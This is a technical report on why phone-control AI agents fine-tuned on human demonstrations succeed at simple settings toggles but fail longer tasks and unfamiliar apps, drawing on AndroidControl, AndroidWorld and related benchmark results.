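# Why phone-control agents trained on demonstrations manage settings toggles but fail harder tasks

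## How a phone agent is trained on demonstrations and tested

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates a device through its screen, by tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. On a phone, the user states a goal in ordinary language, such as "turn bluetooth off", and the agent pursues it one action at a time. Some developers build these agents by prompting a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o. Others further train a smaller pretrained model on demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing tasks on a phone. The smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, but they tend to complete only short tasks that resemble the recordings, such as switching Bluetooth on, and to fail most tasks that need many steps or unfamiliar apps.

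Much of the evidence comes from one research group, at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and University College London, which trained models on the AndroidControl dataset and tested them live on the AndroidWorld benchmark. *AppVLM* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that takes screenshots as input. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only model with 8 billion parameters. It reports that after training on demonstrations alone, the model solved mostly easy tasks close to its training data, such as turning Bluetooth or Wi-Fi on or off.

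### One turn of the agent

At each turn, the model receives the goal, the current screen and a history of the actions so far, and returns one action. A surrounding program carries out that action on the phone, captures the new screen and starts the next turn.

The model can receive the screen as a screenshot or as text from the accessibility tree, Android's structured description of the elements on screen. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), the Google paper that introduced AndroidControl, used text only. Its program turns the tree into a flat list and gives each element a label, a position and a status, such as whether a switch is on. Screens in AndroidControl hold about 200 elements on average, so the program drops those without text, except switches and text boxes. The AppVLM model instead gets a screenshot with a numbered box around each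 clickable element, plus the goal and the last five actions in words. None of these agents keeps earlier screens, so they can't look back at a number that appeared two screens ago.

The agent outputs a short string in a fixed format that names an action and its target. The possible actions are tap, long-press, type, scroll in one of four directions, go home, go back, open a named app, and wait. Li and colleagues added a "terminate" action, which their agent uses to declare the task finished or impossible. Their recordings contain no such action, so they inserted one at the end of each.

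For example, the goal might be "Turn bluetooth off" on a phone where Bluetooth is on. In the first turn, the model gets the goal, the home screen and an empty history, and should output the action that opens Settings. In the second, it gets the main Settings screen and a history of one action, and might tap the search bar. If it does, it next gets the search page, where the recent results include Wi-Fi and Bluetooth with a switch beside each, and it should tap the Bluetooth switch. In the fourth turn, it gets the same page with that switch off and should output "terminate".

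The route is invented, but the third screen is real, and Li and colleagues print the list that their program made from it. The "Bluetooth" label and its switch are separate entries in that list. Neither the Bluetooth switch nor the Wi-Fi switch has its own text, so the program labels both "Switch", and only their positions distinguish them. The Bluetooth label is 741 pixels down the screen and its switch is at 772, while the Wi-Fi label is at 516 and its switch is at 546. A tap at (943, 772) therefore completes the task, while a tap at (943, 546) disconnects the phone from Wi-Fi. Even this toggle task requires some care, but only at one of its four turns.

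### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is further training of a pretrained model to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. A recording of a six-step task becomes six training examples. Each pairs an input (the goal g, the screen s and the history h) with the action a that the demonstrator took next. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

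L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | g, s, h) ]

Here π_θ(a | g, s, h) is the probability the model gives the demonstrator's action, and E is the average over all recorded steps. A step contributes about 0.1 to the average if the model gives that action a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. Since an action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Papoudakis and colleagues write the loss in this token-by-token form in the AppVLM paper.

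This formula does not measure whether the agent completes the task. The same paper also defines the quantity the user cares about, which SFT never computes. It is a reward of 1 if the run ends with the goal achieved and 0 otherwise, averaged over tasks.

A model that copied the demonstrators perfectly would complete the tasks they completed, but an imperfect model can have a low training loss and still fail. The loss averages over steps, so a wrong tap that ruins the task can add no more to it than a missing "wait" that changes nothing. The loss also counts only the demonstrator's choice as correct. If the demonstrator reached the Bluetooth switch through the "Connected devices" menu, the loss penalizes a model that favours the search bar, although both routes work. The training set also contains only screens that a person reached, usually by a sensible path because annotators were told to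 avoid unnecessary actions, so the model gets little practice on the screens that follow its own mistakes.

Researchers measure these agents in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of recorded steps at which the model predicts the demonstrator's action. Li and colleagues count a tap as correct if it lands anywhere inside the right element, and they accept a few equivalent actions, such as tapping an app's icon instead of using the "open app" command. Task success rate is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes on a live phone or an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. Step accuracy is close to what SFT trains for and can be measured from recordings alone, while task success rate requires a working device and a way to check the outcome.

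### AndroidControl

AndroidControl holds 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps. Li and colleagues collected them over a year from 20 paid annotators, who each had several weeks of training first. A language model wrote generic descriptions of what apps in 40 categories can do, for example "in a note taking app you can create a new note with details". The annotators turned each description into one or more concrete tasks in any app they liked, so the apps range from Settings and Gmail to Amazon, Spotify and little-known regional ones. For the last four months, the annotators also played 20 invented personas, with jobs, hobbies and weekend plans, to make the tasks more varied.

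For each task, the annotator wrote a high-level instruction stating the overall goal, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". The instruction had to be unambiguous and name the app unless the app was obvious. The annotator then did the task on a physical Pixel phone, controlling it from a web page that logged every screen and action. Before each action, the annotator typed a low-level instruction describing it, such as "set the hours to 6". Researchers can use these low-level instructions to separate an agent's ability to work out what to do next from its ability to find the right element once told what to do.

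The tasks are mostly short. Leaving out the shortest and longest 5%, they take between 1 and 13 steps, and the average is 5.5. Nearly all of them are different, with 14,548 distinct instructions among the 15,283 recordings. The dataset therefore covers many situations but gives a model only one example of most of them.

Li and colleagues set aside four test sets, alongside a small validation set of 137 demonstrations:

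| Part of AndroidControl | Demonstrations | Recorded steps | Apps | What is absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13,604 | 74,722 | 769 | – |
| In-domain test | 721 | 3,897 | 296 | Nothing; a random draw from the same mix |
| Unseen-app test | 631 | 3,475 | 64 | The apps |
| Unseen-task test | 803 | 4,464 | 90 | The tasks |
| Unseen-category test | 700 | 3,891 | 68 | Whole categories of app |

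The last three test sets are out-of-domain, meaning they contain apps, tasks or categories that are not in the training data. They overlap, because a demonstration from an unseen category also involves an unseen app and an unseen task, so their results are not independent. Demonstrations average 5.4 to 5.6 steps in every row, so comparing the test sets can show how an unfamiliar app affects step accuracy, but not how a longer task does.

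### AndroidWorld

An agent cannot act in AndroidControl's recordings, so the live test uses AndroidWorld. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulated Pixel 6 phone on which an agent attempts 116 tasks across 20 apps. Some of the apps, such as Settings and Contacts, come with Android. The others are free, open-source apps that need no login, such as the note-taking app Markor and the recipe manager Broccoli.

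Each of the 116 tasks is a template with blanks, such as "Create a new contact for {name}. Their number is {number}." The environment fills the blanks at random, so one template yields a practically unlimited number of instances. It also resets the phone before each run, including the clock, which always starts at 15:34 on 15 October 2023.

A program decides whether the agent has succeeded, mostly by inspecting the state of the device. For a text message, it checks the phone's message database for the right words sent to the right number. For a file deletion, it checks that the file is gone, and for Bluetooth, it queries the operating system. In a few tasks where the state is hard to access, it checks the elements on the screen instead. The agent can take any route, and can still pass after recovering from a mistake, as long as it stays within the step limit, which is usually about twice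 the number of steps a person needs.

Sixty-one tasks are labelled easy, 36 medium and 19 hard. The labels come from six volunteers with programming skills, who did the tasks, rated their difficulty and estimated the number of steps. Each volunteer had an equal share of the tasks, so each label probably reflects one person's judgement. The labels also measure difficulty for people, and a task that is easy for a programmer can still be very different from anything in AndroidControl. Two software engineers, with one attempt at each task, succeeded on 80%. Most of their failures came from misreadings and small mistakes such as a wrong file extension.

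Fifteen of the templates involve the Settings app. Twelve of these cover a single setting: turning Bluetooth on or off, turning Wi-Fi on or off, or setting brightness to its maximum or minimum. Only brightness is controlled with a slider. Each of these six tasks has two versions. In the second, which the benchmark marks "verify", the phone is already in the requested state and the agent only has to confirm it. All twelve templates have a limit of 10 steps, which implies that a person would need about five. Two more templates combine tasks (turn Wi-Fi off and then Bluetooth on; turn Wi-Fi on and then open an app), and the last asks the agent to open a named app, which may be Settings.

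The Huawei group used 82 of the 116 templates for AppVLM and 80 for *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, leaving out question-answering, verification and drawing tasks. Their agents had no action for giving an answer or drawing freehand. The group dropped the verification tasks because its test checks for success after every step, so a task that starts out complete would pass automatically. Most of the dropped tasks were easy, and in the AppVLM subset the easy share falls from 53% to 46%. Overall scores in these two papers are therefore probably a little lower than the same agents would get on the full benchmark. On the other hand, a run ends as soon as the check passes, so the agents never have to recognise that they have finished.

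AndroidWorld is no longer a hard test for the best systems. When Rawles and colleagues introduced it, their strongest agent completed 30.6% of the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AndroidWorld* page now lists three public agents at 77%, 91% and 95%, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% with a method that breaks tasks into parts. The failures discussed in this report are therefore tied to training on demonstrations and are not shared by all phone agents. Scores also depend on the test set-up. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports that one open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, completed 56 of the 116 tasks in an ordinary emulator but 27 when the benchmark ran inside a Docker container (a self-contained software package). Comparing results within one study is therefore much more reliable than comparing headline figures from two.

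### Distribution shift and its parts

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. For a phone agent, the goals, apps, screens, actions or task lengths can differ. All of these differ when a model is trained on AndroidControl and tested on AndroidWorld.

Goals in AndroidControl and AndroidWorld differ mainly in phrasing. Most high-level instructions in AndroidControl are 8 to 34 words long, while AndroidWorld's "Turn wifi off" is three. Papoudakis and colleagues call AndroidControl's instructions wordy compared with AndroidWorld's more imperative style.

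The same paper reports that almost all AndroidWorld apps are missing from AndroidControl, although the two cover similar kinds of task. Settings is an exception, since AndroidControl's annotators used it too.

Screens that were not in the training demonstrations can appear in familiar apps as well as new ones. The phone may run a different version of Android, a text box may already contain text, or a wrong tap may have opened a menu that no demonstrator had reason to open. This last case arises only when the agent controls the phone itself, so tests on recorded demonstrations can't include it.

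AndroidControl and AndroidWorld have nearly the same set of actions, but the actions are used at different rates. Long-presses make up 0.2% of the AndroidControl training set, while AndroidWorld tasks regularly require them, for instance to clear a text box. Task length differs most among the longest tasks. Nine AndroidWorld tasks need more than 20 steps even when done optimally, and one, saving a route in a map app, needs 60.

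Because these differences occur together, a low score on AndroidWorld alone does not show the cause. Turning Bluetooth off resembles the training data in most respects, since the app is familiar and the task takes only a few taps. Adding several recipes to Broccoli, with a limit of 68 steps, differs from the training data in at least two ways, since the task is long and the app is very probably new to the model. An agent that manages the first task and fails the second might be struggling with the app, the length or both. AndroidControl's own test sets help separate these causes because they change the app or the task but keep the same annotators, recording tool, set of actions and average length.

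## What fine-tuned agents solve and what they fail

In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open text model from Meta, on AndroidControl's training set and ran it three times on their 80 AndroidWorld tasks. With no practice on a live phone, it completed 38.9% of the easy tasks, 9.5% of the medium ones, and 4.2% of the hard ones. Its overall completion rate was 22.1%.

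These rates fit a split of 36 easy, 28 medium and 16 hard tasks. Over three runs, or 240 attempts, that comes to 42 easy, 8 medium and 2 hard successes. Easy tasks therefore made up 45% of the test but 81% of the successes. (The published overall rate implies 53 successes rather than 52, a difference too small to affect the comparison.) The counts for the harder tasks are very small, and the two hard successes may even be the same task solved in two different runs.

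The model also failed about 22 of the 36 easy tasks in each run. Difficulty alone doesn't explain which ones it managed.

### Which easy tasks it solved

Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the successes to the tasks' similarity to the training data. They say these tasks typically involve system apps, which come with the phone and control it, such as Settings. Their examples are the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi switches. They don't publish results for individual tasks, so nobody else can check how many of the 14 easy successes fit that description.

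Six of AndroidWorld's 15 Settings templates are verification tasks, which the group left out, so at most nine Settings tasks remained. Even if the model solved all nine in every run, about five of its 14 easy successes came from other apps. The four Bluetooth and Wi-Fi switches are examples of what the model could do, but they can account for less than a third of those successes.

Some indirect evidence about the others comes from the group's further training of the same model on live attempts. One chart compares the model's success in each task category near the beginning and at the end of that training. Success in the System and Audio categories was already high near the beginning and rose little. According to the group, the fine-tuned model already did well on these tasks because they resemble the demonstrations. Success rose most in the Files, Maps and Markor categories, which suggests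 that the model had failed most of those tasks when it was trained only on demonstrations.

This chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Its early bars describe a model that had already begun live training, and according to the paper, those first steps also reinforced what the model could do. The paper's claim of resemblance is also a judgement, since it doesn't measure how similar each AndroidWorld task is to anything in AndroidControl. The tasks that resemble the demonstrations also tend to be short, like the Bluetooth switch, so either familiarity or brevity could explain the agent's success on them.

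Separating the effect of task length from that of similarity to the training data would require comparing equally short tasks that differ in how closely they resemble that data. No one appears to have published such a comparison for AndroidWorld. Scores for individual tasks would help a little, because one task in the benchmark is to turn Wi-Fi off and then Bluetooth on. It uses the same screens as the single switches but takes more steps, so if a model managed each switch but failed the combination, that would suggest that length is the problem.

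### Other models trained on demonstrations

The AppVLM paper, from seven months earlier, shows the same pattern. Papoudakis and colleagues used 82 tasks and again averaged three runs. AppVLM-base is their 3-billion-parameter model after training on AndroidControl and before any live practice. They also tested an earlier fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The table adds two models from other groups that appear in the same comparisons.

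| Model | Parameters | AndroidWorld tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, September 2025 | 8 billion | 80 | 38.9% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 22.1% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro | 7 billion | 80 | 40.7% | 11.9% | 6.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3, February 2025 | 8 billion | 82 | 31.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| AppVLM-base | 3 billion | 82 | 21.9% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| InfiGUIAgent | 2 billion | Not the same set | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |

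Easy tasks accounted for 89% of AppVLM-base's successes and 84% of the earlier Llama-3's. Only three of AppVLM-base's 246 attempts were successes on medium or hard tasks.

The two Llama-3 models differ by almost five points overall, even though both started from Llama-3-8B, learned from AndroidControl and read the screen as text. The two extra tasks in the February set explain very little of that gap. Some of it is probably chance and some comes from details of the training or the input, so a difference of a few points between two models in the table means little.

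OS-Atlas-Pro had much broader training than the others. Its developers first trained it to locate elements on 2.3 million screenshots and then fine-tuned it on several sets of demonstrations, including AndroidControl. It scored less than two points higher than the September Llama-3, which is within the margin of error.

The InfiGUIAgent row deserves the least weight. The Huawei group copied its figures from that model's own paper, and they don't fit the 82 tasks. Completing a quarter of the 38 easy tasks would already give 11.6% overall, but the row lists 9.0%. The row still shows that a third group's small fine-tuned model completed some easy tasks and no harder ones.

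### Prompted agents also do worse on harder tasks

A model that solves mostly easy tasks might simply be a weak agent, since all agents are more likely to fail harder tasks. Both Huawei papers include agents that prompt GPT-4o without fine-tuning. T3A gives GPT-4o the screen as text and prompts it to summarise the previous step, then to choose the next action. M3A works the same way but adds a screenshot with numbered boxes. SeeAct prompts GPT-4o to describe the next action, then to identify the matching element on the screen.

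These agents also do much worse on harder tasks. On the 80 tasks, T3A completed 66.7% of the easy ones, 21.4% of the medium ones and 12.5% of the hard ones. Easy tasks made up 24 of its 32 successes, or 75%, not far below the fine-tuned Llama-3's 81%.

Whether the fine-tuned models' success rates fall more steeply than T3A's depends on the measure. In percentage points, T3A drops further between easy and medium tasks (45 points against 29) because it starts higher. The table gives two other measures, calculated from the success counts that the published rates imply. The first is the success rate on medium tasks divided by the rate on easy tasks. The second is the odds of success (successes divided by failures) on easy tasks divided by the odds on medium tasks.

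| Agent | Tasks | Easy | Medium | Medium rate ÷ easy rate | Easy odds ÷ medium odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 80 | 38.9% | 9.5% | 0.24 | 6.0 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro, fine-tuned | 80 | 40.7% | 11.9% | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| SeeAct, prompted | 80 | 36.1% | 17.9% | 0.49 | 2.6 |
| M3A, prompted | 80 | 61.1% | 21.4% | 0.35 | 5.8 |
| T3A, prompted | 80 | 66.7% | 21.4% | 0.32 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 82 | 31.6% | 6.0% | 0.19 | 7.3 |
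| AppVLM-base, fine-tuned | 82 | 21.9% | 2.4% | 0.11 | 11.5 |
| SeeAct, prompted | 82 | 34.2% | 15.5% | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| M3A, prompted | 82 | 60.5% | 20.2% | 0.33 | 6.0 |
| T3A, prompted | 82 | 64.9% | 26.2% | 0.40 | 5.2 |

Success rates fall more steeply from easy to medium tasks for every fine-tuned model than for any prompted agent, if the drop is measured as a ratio of rates. The fine-tuned models keep 11% to 29% of their easy-task success rate, while the prompted agents keep 32% to 49%. The two groups overlap if the drop is measured as a ratio of odds, and T3A on the 80 tasks then falls more steeply than the fine-tuned Llama-3.

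SeeAct is the closest match to the fine-tuned Llama-3 in total successes. It completed 18 of the 80 tasks, 13 easy and 5 medium. Llama-3 averaged between 17 and 18, with 14 easy, fewer than 3 medium and fewer than 1 hard. This suggests that easy tasks make up a larger share of the fine-tuned model's successes, but the difference is about two medium tasks, and the September paper's SeeAct result comes from a single run.

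The difference in overall success is much more certain. T3A completed about 15 more tasks per run than the fine-tuned Llama-3, and 10 of those were tasks that people find easy. Unfamiliar apps and screens could explain many of the fine-tuned model's failures, but the model could also simply be less capable.

### Earlier fine-tuned agents

An older comparison found an even wider gap. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven agents on up to 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps, most of them third-party. The four fine-tuned agents completed between 1.0% and 3.7% of the 300 single-app tasks and none of the 40 multi-app tasks. The seven agents that prompt GPT-4o completed between 26% and 54% of the single-app tasks, and the best of them completed 15% of the multi-app tasks.

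The fine-tuned agents also had trouble stopping. On the English single-app tasks, OdysseyAgent ran to the step limit every time and Auto-UI did so 94% of the time. Whenever Auto-UI or CogAgent declared a task finished, it was wrong.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to produce actions for a fixed set of screens, so they could not handle unfamiliar screens or recover after a wrong tap. They did not test this explanation separately. The four models are also not purely SFT, since DigiRL was also trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged most of the benchmark's outcomes. Its verdicts agreed well with people's, but a success rate of 1% is only three tasks out of 300, so a few wrong verdicts could change the order of the four models, though they could not close a gap of more than 20 points.

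### What these scores leave out

All of these comparisons are between small models and a very large one. The fine-tuned models in the Huawei papers have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but the September paper assumes one trillion parameters for a chart. Some of the gap may therefore come from how much the small models had learned before fine-tuning.

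*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, a paper from the company Minitap, shows how much the choice of model can affect success. Minitap's agent divides its work among several prompted models. When Minitap replaced the model that chooses the actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, success on 90 AndroidWorld tasks fell from 79% to 10%. This comparison involved no fine-tuning on demonstrations. Neither Huawei paper lists a score for Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 22% came from the demonstrations.

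The scoring in those papers is also generous, because a run ends as soon as the phone reaches the right state. An agent passes if it switches Bluetooth off, even if it doesn't notice and would have switched it on again at the next step. SPA-Bench's results suggest that a real user would meet this problem often. The rule applies to every difficulty level, so it probably raises the scores more than it changes the gap between easy and hard tasks.

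### Where scores stand in late 2026

The best systems now complete nearly all AndroidWorld tasks. The benchmark's public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% on 9 November 2026, according to *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*. Minitap's agent averaged 98.0% over three runs with new task details, and it completed 94.0% of the tasks every time.

Small models have also become much better. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 80.2% for a 9-billion-parameter model and 84.0% for a 27-billion-parameter one. Demonstrations were only part of their training. Ant Group first trained them on many checked runs on phones, websites and desktops, then used reinforcement learning on single steps, and finally had several specialised models score the new model's own outputs. Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose model that the smaller version is built on, scores 57.8% without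 any of this training. The test set-ups differ, but that is more than twice the score of the Llama-3 fine-tuned in 2025, which again suggests that the starting model matters.

MobileWorld is a harder benchmark with longer tasks that often involve several apps. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* lists scores on the 117 tasks that an agent can complete through the screen alone, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen-UI-Agent-27B leads with 82.1%, and UI-Venus-2-27B is second with 76.1%. Both are ahead of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6-Sol, which completes 70.1% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3, which completes 74.4%. Slightly older small agents score far lower here than on AndroidWorld. MAI-UI-8B drops from 70.7% to 27.5%, and UI-Venus-1.5-8B drops from 73.7% to 22.2%. The training of UI-Venus-1.5-8B included live reinforcement learning, so models trained only on demonstrations are not the only ones that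 manage simpler tasks but fail longer ones.

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern across four levels of task difficulty, from L1 (easy) to L4 (very hard). It provides 256 test tasks and 28 apps on a simulated phone that runs in a web browser.

| Agent | L1 (20 tasks) | L2 (73) | L3 (83) | L4 (80) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.5% | 83.6% | 63.3% | 21.9% | 58.8% |
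| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 100% | 93.2% | 48.2% | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 86.2% | 33.6% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 20.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 85.0% | 21.9% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 76.2% | 26.0% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.5% | 21.9% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 13.8% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 83.8% | 17.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.2% | 12.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 9.4% |

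The five agents from AutoGLM to Step-GUI are small models trained specifically to operate screens, several with reinforcement learning as well as demonstrations. They complete most L1 tasks, between a sixth and a third of L2 tasks, and almost no L4 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate drops much less from L1 to L2.

Part of this fall follows from how Wu and colleagues set the levels. They ran eight models on all the tasks and then sorted the tasks by average success, with L1 requiring at least 75%. Five of those models are the small agents in the table, and the other three are large and proprietary. Even if the three large models always succeed at a task, it reaches L1 only if the small agents average at least 60% on it. L1 therefore consists largely of tasks that small agents can do, so a sharp fall after it is to be expected. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model without that specialised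 training, is a useful check because Wu and colleagues left it out of the sorting. Its success rate falls at least as steeply.

Small models don't necessarily score low on MobileGym either. Ant Group reports that UI-Venus-2-9B completes 52.7% of the tasks and the 27-billion-parameter version 60.5%. Comparisons between papers need care, though, because *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports only 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MobileGym, about half the figure that Wu and colleagues published.

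*AppDeltaWorld* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on MobileGym before and after supervised fine-tuning, a comparison the Huawei papers don't make. More than half of the training data came from synthetic runs rather than recordings of people, so the experiment is similar to the AndroidControl one but doesn't repeat it. After fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.8% at L1, from 13.4% to 19.5% at L2, from 3.6% to 5.1% at L3, and from 0% to 0.9% at L4.

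Fine-tuning increased the number of tasks the model completed by about ten out of 256. Roughly eight of those additional tasks were at L1 and L2, which hold only 93 of the tasks. The success rate at L2 grew by almost half, so fine-tuning helped beyond the easiest level. But the fine-tuned model still failed about 97% of the 163 tasks at L3 and L4.

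## Familiar and unfamiliar apps

Two studies help separate the effect of an unfamiliar app from the effect of a harder task. Li and colleagues used AndroidControl's recordings to compare step accuracy in Google's own apps and third-party apps. Tran, Koh and colleagues gave live agents the same goals in different apps (*Same Tasks, Different Apps*, 2026).

### Google's apps and third-party apps

Li and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, on increasing numbers of demonstrations and measured its accuracy on 500 steps drawn at random from AndroidControl's test sets. In one condition the model received only the high-level instruction, and in the other it also received the low-level instruction for each step.

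| Demonstrations used | High-level: Google apps | High-level: third-party | Gap in points | Ratio | Low-level: Google apps | Low-level: third-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 18.9% | 11.2 | 1.59 | 41.5% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 26.2% | 12.6 | 1.48 | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 36.9% | 28.0% | 8.9 | 1.32 | 58.5% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 48.5% | 35.8% | 12.7 | 1.35 | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| 1,000 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 16.4 | 1.33 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
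| 10,000 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 20.1 | 1.37 | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| All 13,604 | 82.5% | 58.7% | 23.8 | 1.41 | 86.8% | 85.0% |

With only the high-level instruction, the fully fine-tuned model chose the right action at 82.5% of steps in Google's apps and 58.7% in third-party apps. Adding the low-level instruction raised these figures to 86.8% and 85.0%. So in third-party apps, the model could usually find and operate a control once a person had described the step, but it was much worse at working out what the step should be.

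Fine-tuning tripled the model's step accuracy in third-party apps and raised it 2.7-fold in Google's. The gap between them roughly doubled in percentage points, from 11.2 to 23.8, but the ratio of Google-app accuracy to third-party accuracy fell from 1.59 to 1.41.

The ratio has a weakness, though. It tends to shrink as accuracy rises, since neither figure can go above 100%. Errors give a different picture: fine-tuning removed 75% of them in Google's apps and 49% in third-party apps. The fall in the ratio also came entirely from the first ten demonstrations. After that the ratio crept up, while the gap in points grew to more than two and a half times its size. (In the last row, Li and colleagues also let fine-tuning adjust more of the model's weights, so extra data may not explain all of the final increase.)

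The published high-level percentages fit a sample of only about 103 steps in Google's apps and 397 in third-party apps. With so few Google steps, the final gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could be anywhere from 15 to 33 points. The gap before fine-tuning could be anywhere from 2 to 21. Chance could therefore explain much of the apparent doubling and all of the fall in the ratio. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because steps from the same app or recording are not independent. The steady widening from row to row is weaker evidence than it seems, because every row uses the same 500 steps.

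Google's apps are also a broader group than system apps. Li and colleagues include Gmail and Google Maps as well as Settings, and they give no separate figure for Settings. The 82.5% therefore doesn't measure how well the model handles the settings toggles that fine-tuned agents tend to manage.

### Why Google's apps might be easier

Li and colleagues argue that the gap exists because popular apps tend to have better-labelled accessibility trees and friendlier interfaces. They say the comparison confirms this, but they didn't measure the labels, so it shows only that the gap exists. Their explanation is plausible, since their text-only agent may not receive unlabelled icons at all.

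The low-level results don't fit this explanation well. An agent told to tap the plus button has to find that button in its input, so poor labels should hurt it here too. Li and colleagues conclude that accurate screen descriptions matter most when a task needs more reasoning. They could be right, since labels on the surrounding elements may help the model work out where it is in the app. Their test also leaves out the worst cases, because they discarded every tap whose target was missing from the tree.

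*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counted labels in about half of AndroidControl's demonstrations. Of the elements that needed a written description because they showed no text, 57.3% had one. The share was almost the same in the in-domain test set (55.2%) and the unseen-app test set (54.8%), although the fully fine-tuned PaLM 2S is about 12 points less accurate on unseen apps. Missing labels therefore don't explain why unseen apps are harder. They could still explain the advantage of Google's apps, which the paper does not report separately.

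Their results show that good labels aren't necessary for the easiest tasks. Only 27.2% of input controls, including switches and text fields, had descriptions, the lowest share of any type. The Bluetooth switch lacks one too, yet fine-tuned agents can turn Bluetooth on or off.

Elements missing from the tree stop some agents. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o and o4-mini to do 75 tasks in 25 apps. In about a third of the runs, the program that reads the screen failed to fetch the app's interface, and the run ended early. Adding screenshots raised success by only 4 or 5 points. A screenshot could show the agent what to do next, but the agent still couldn't act on an element missing from the tree.

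These failures occurred in Google's YouTube and Google Books as well as in Reddit, Instagram and Spotify. Zhang and colleagues had first tried a newer version of Android, but its accessibility service could not fetch detailed trees for most system apps. So Google's apps and system apps are not always easier for an agent to read, although some of these problems may come from the emulator or the software that reads the tree.

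The model may also have trained on more demonstrations from Google's apps than from third-party apps. *Android in the Wild* (2023) reports that Chrome and Google apps were the most common in an earlier set of phone demonstrations. AndroidControl may be similar, but Li and colleagues do not say how many demonstrations it has for each app. Such an imbalance would explain why the gap widens as the training data grows. It can't explain the whole gap, because models not trained on AndroidControl also did better in Google's apps. GPT-4, for example, scored 45.6% there and 28.7% in third-party apps.

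Some of the third-party steps come from apps absent from the training set, but this explains less than half of the gap. The percentages imply that about 221 of the 500 steps are in-domain. The fully fine-tuned model scored 71.5% on those and about 57% on the rest. Even if every Google step were in-domain, that difference would explain only about 10 points of the 24-point gap. The rest of the gap could still come from practice, if the training set has many more demonstrations for Gmail than for a typical third-party app.

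Another possible explanation is knowledge from pretraining. The web presumably has far more instructions for Gmail than for a little-known regional shopping app, so a language model may have learned the route through Gmail before training on any demonstrations. That would help most when the model has only the high-level instruction and hardly at all when a person describes each step, which matches the table. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) offers some general support. It reports that current models have usually learned what individual controls do but lack the knowledge to track an app's state or judge progress through a task. It also finds a close link between such knowledge and success on real tasks.

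Google's apps might also be simpler, with more standard layouts and fewer steps per task. Li and colleagues don't compare the complexity of Google's screens with third-party screens. They report that screens in the unseen-app test set have fewer elements on average than in-domain screens (185 against 222), so crowded screens don't explain why unseen apps are harder.

The AndroidControl results only partly narrow down these explanations. The low-level condition shows that most of the difference comes from choosing the step, and the untuned models show that some of the advantage exists before any training on demonstrations. Prior knowledge and simpler screens explain both findings equally well. Removing the labels from Google's apps at test time would show how much the labels matter, and fine-tuning without any demonstrations in Google's apps would show how much practice matters.

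### The same goal in a different app

Tran and colleagues built a benchmark called AnyAppBench on top of AndroidWorld. It has 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 new, and 100 task templates in ten categories such as notes, contacts and clocks. The goal and the condition for success stay the same when the app changes. For example, an agent asked to set an alarm for 6:00 PM succeeds in any clock app if it leaves an alarm enabled for that time. Tran and colleagues kept only the 520 combinations of task and app that a person could complete with the same basic actions as the agents.

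Eleven agents that received only the instruction completed 38.7% of the tasks in the original AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Switching to the new apps lowered their success rate by 11.4 percentage points (confidence interval 9.1 to 14.1), a loss of about three of every ten successes.

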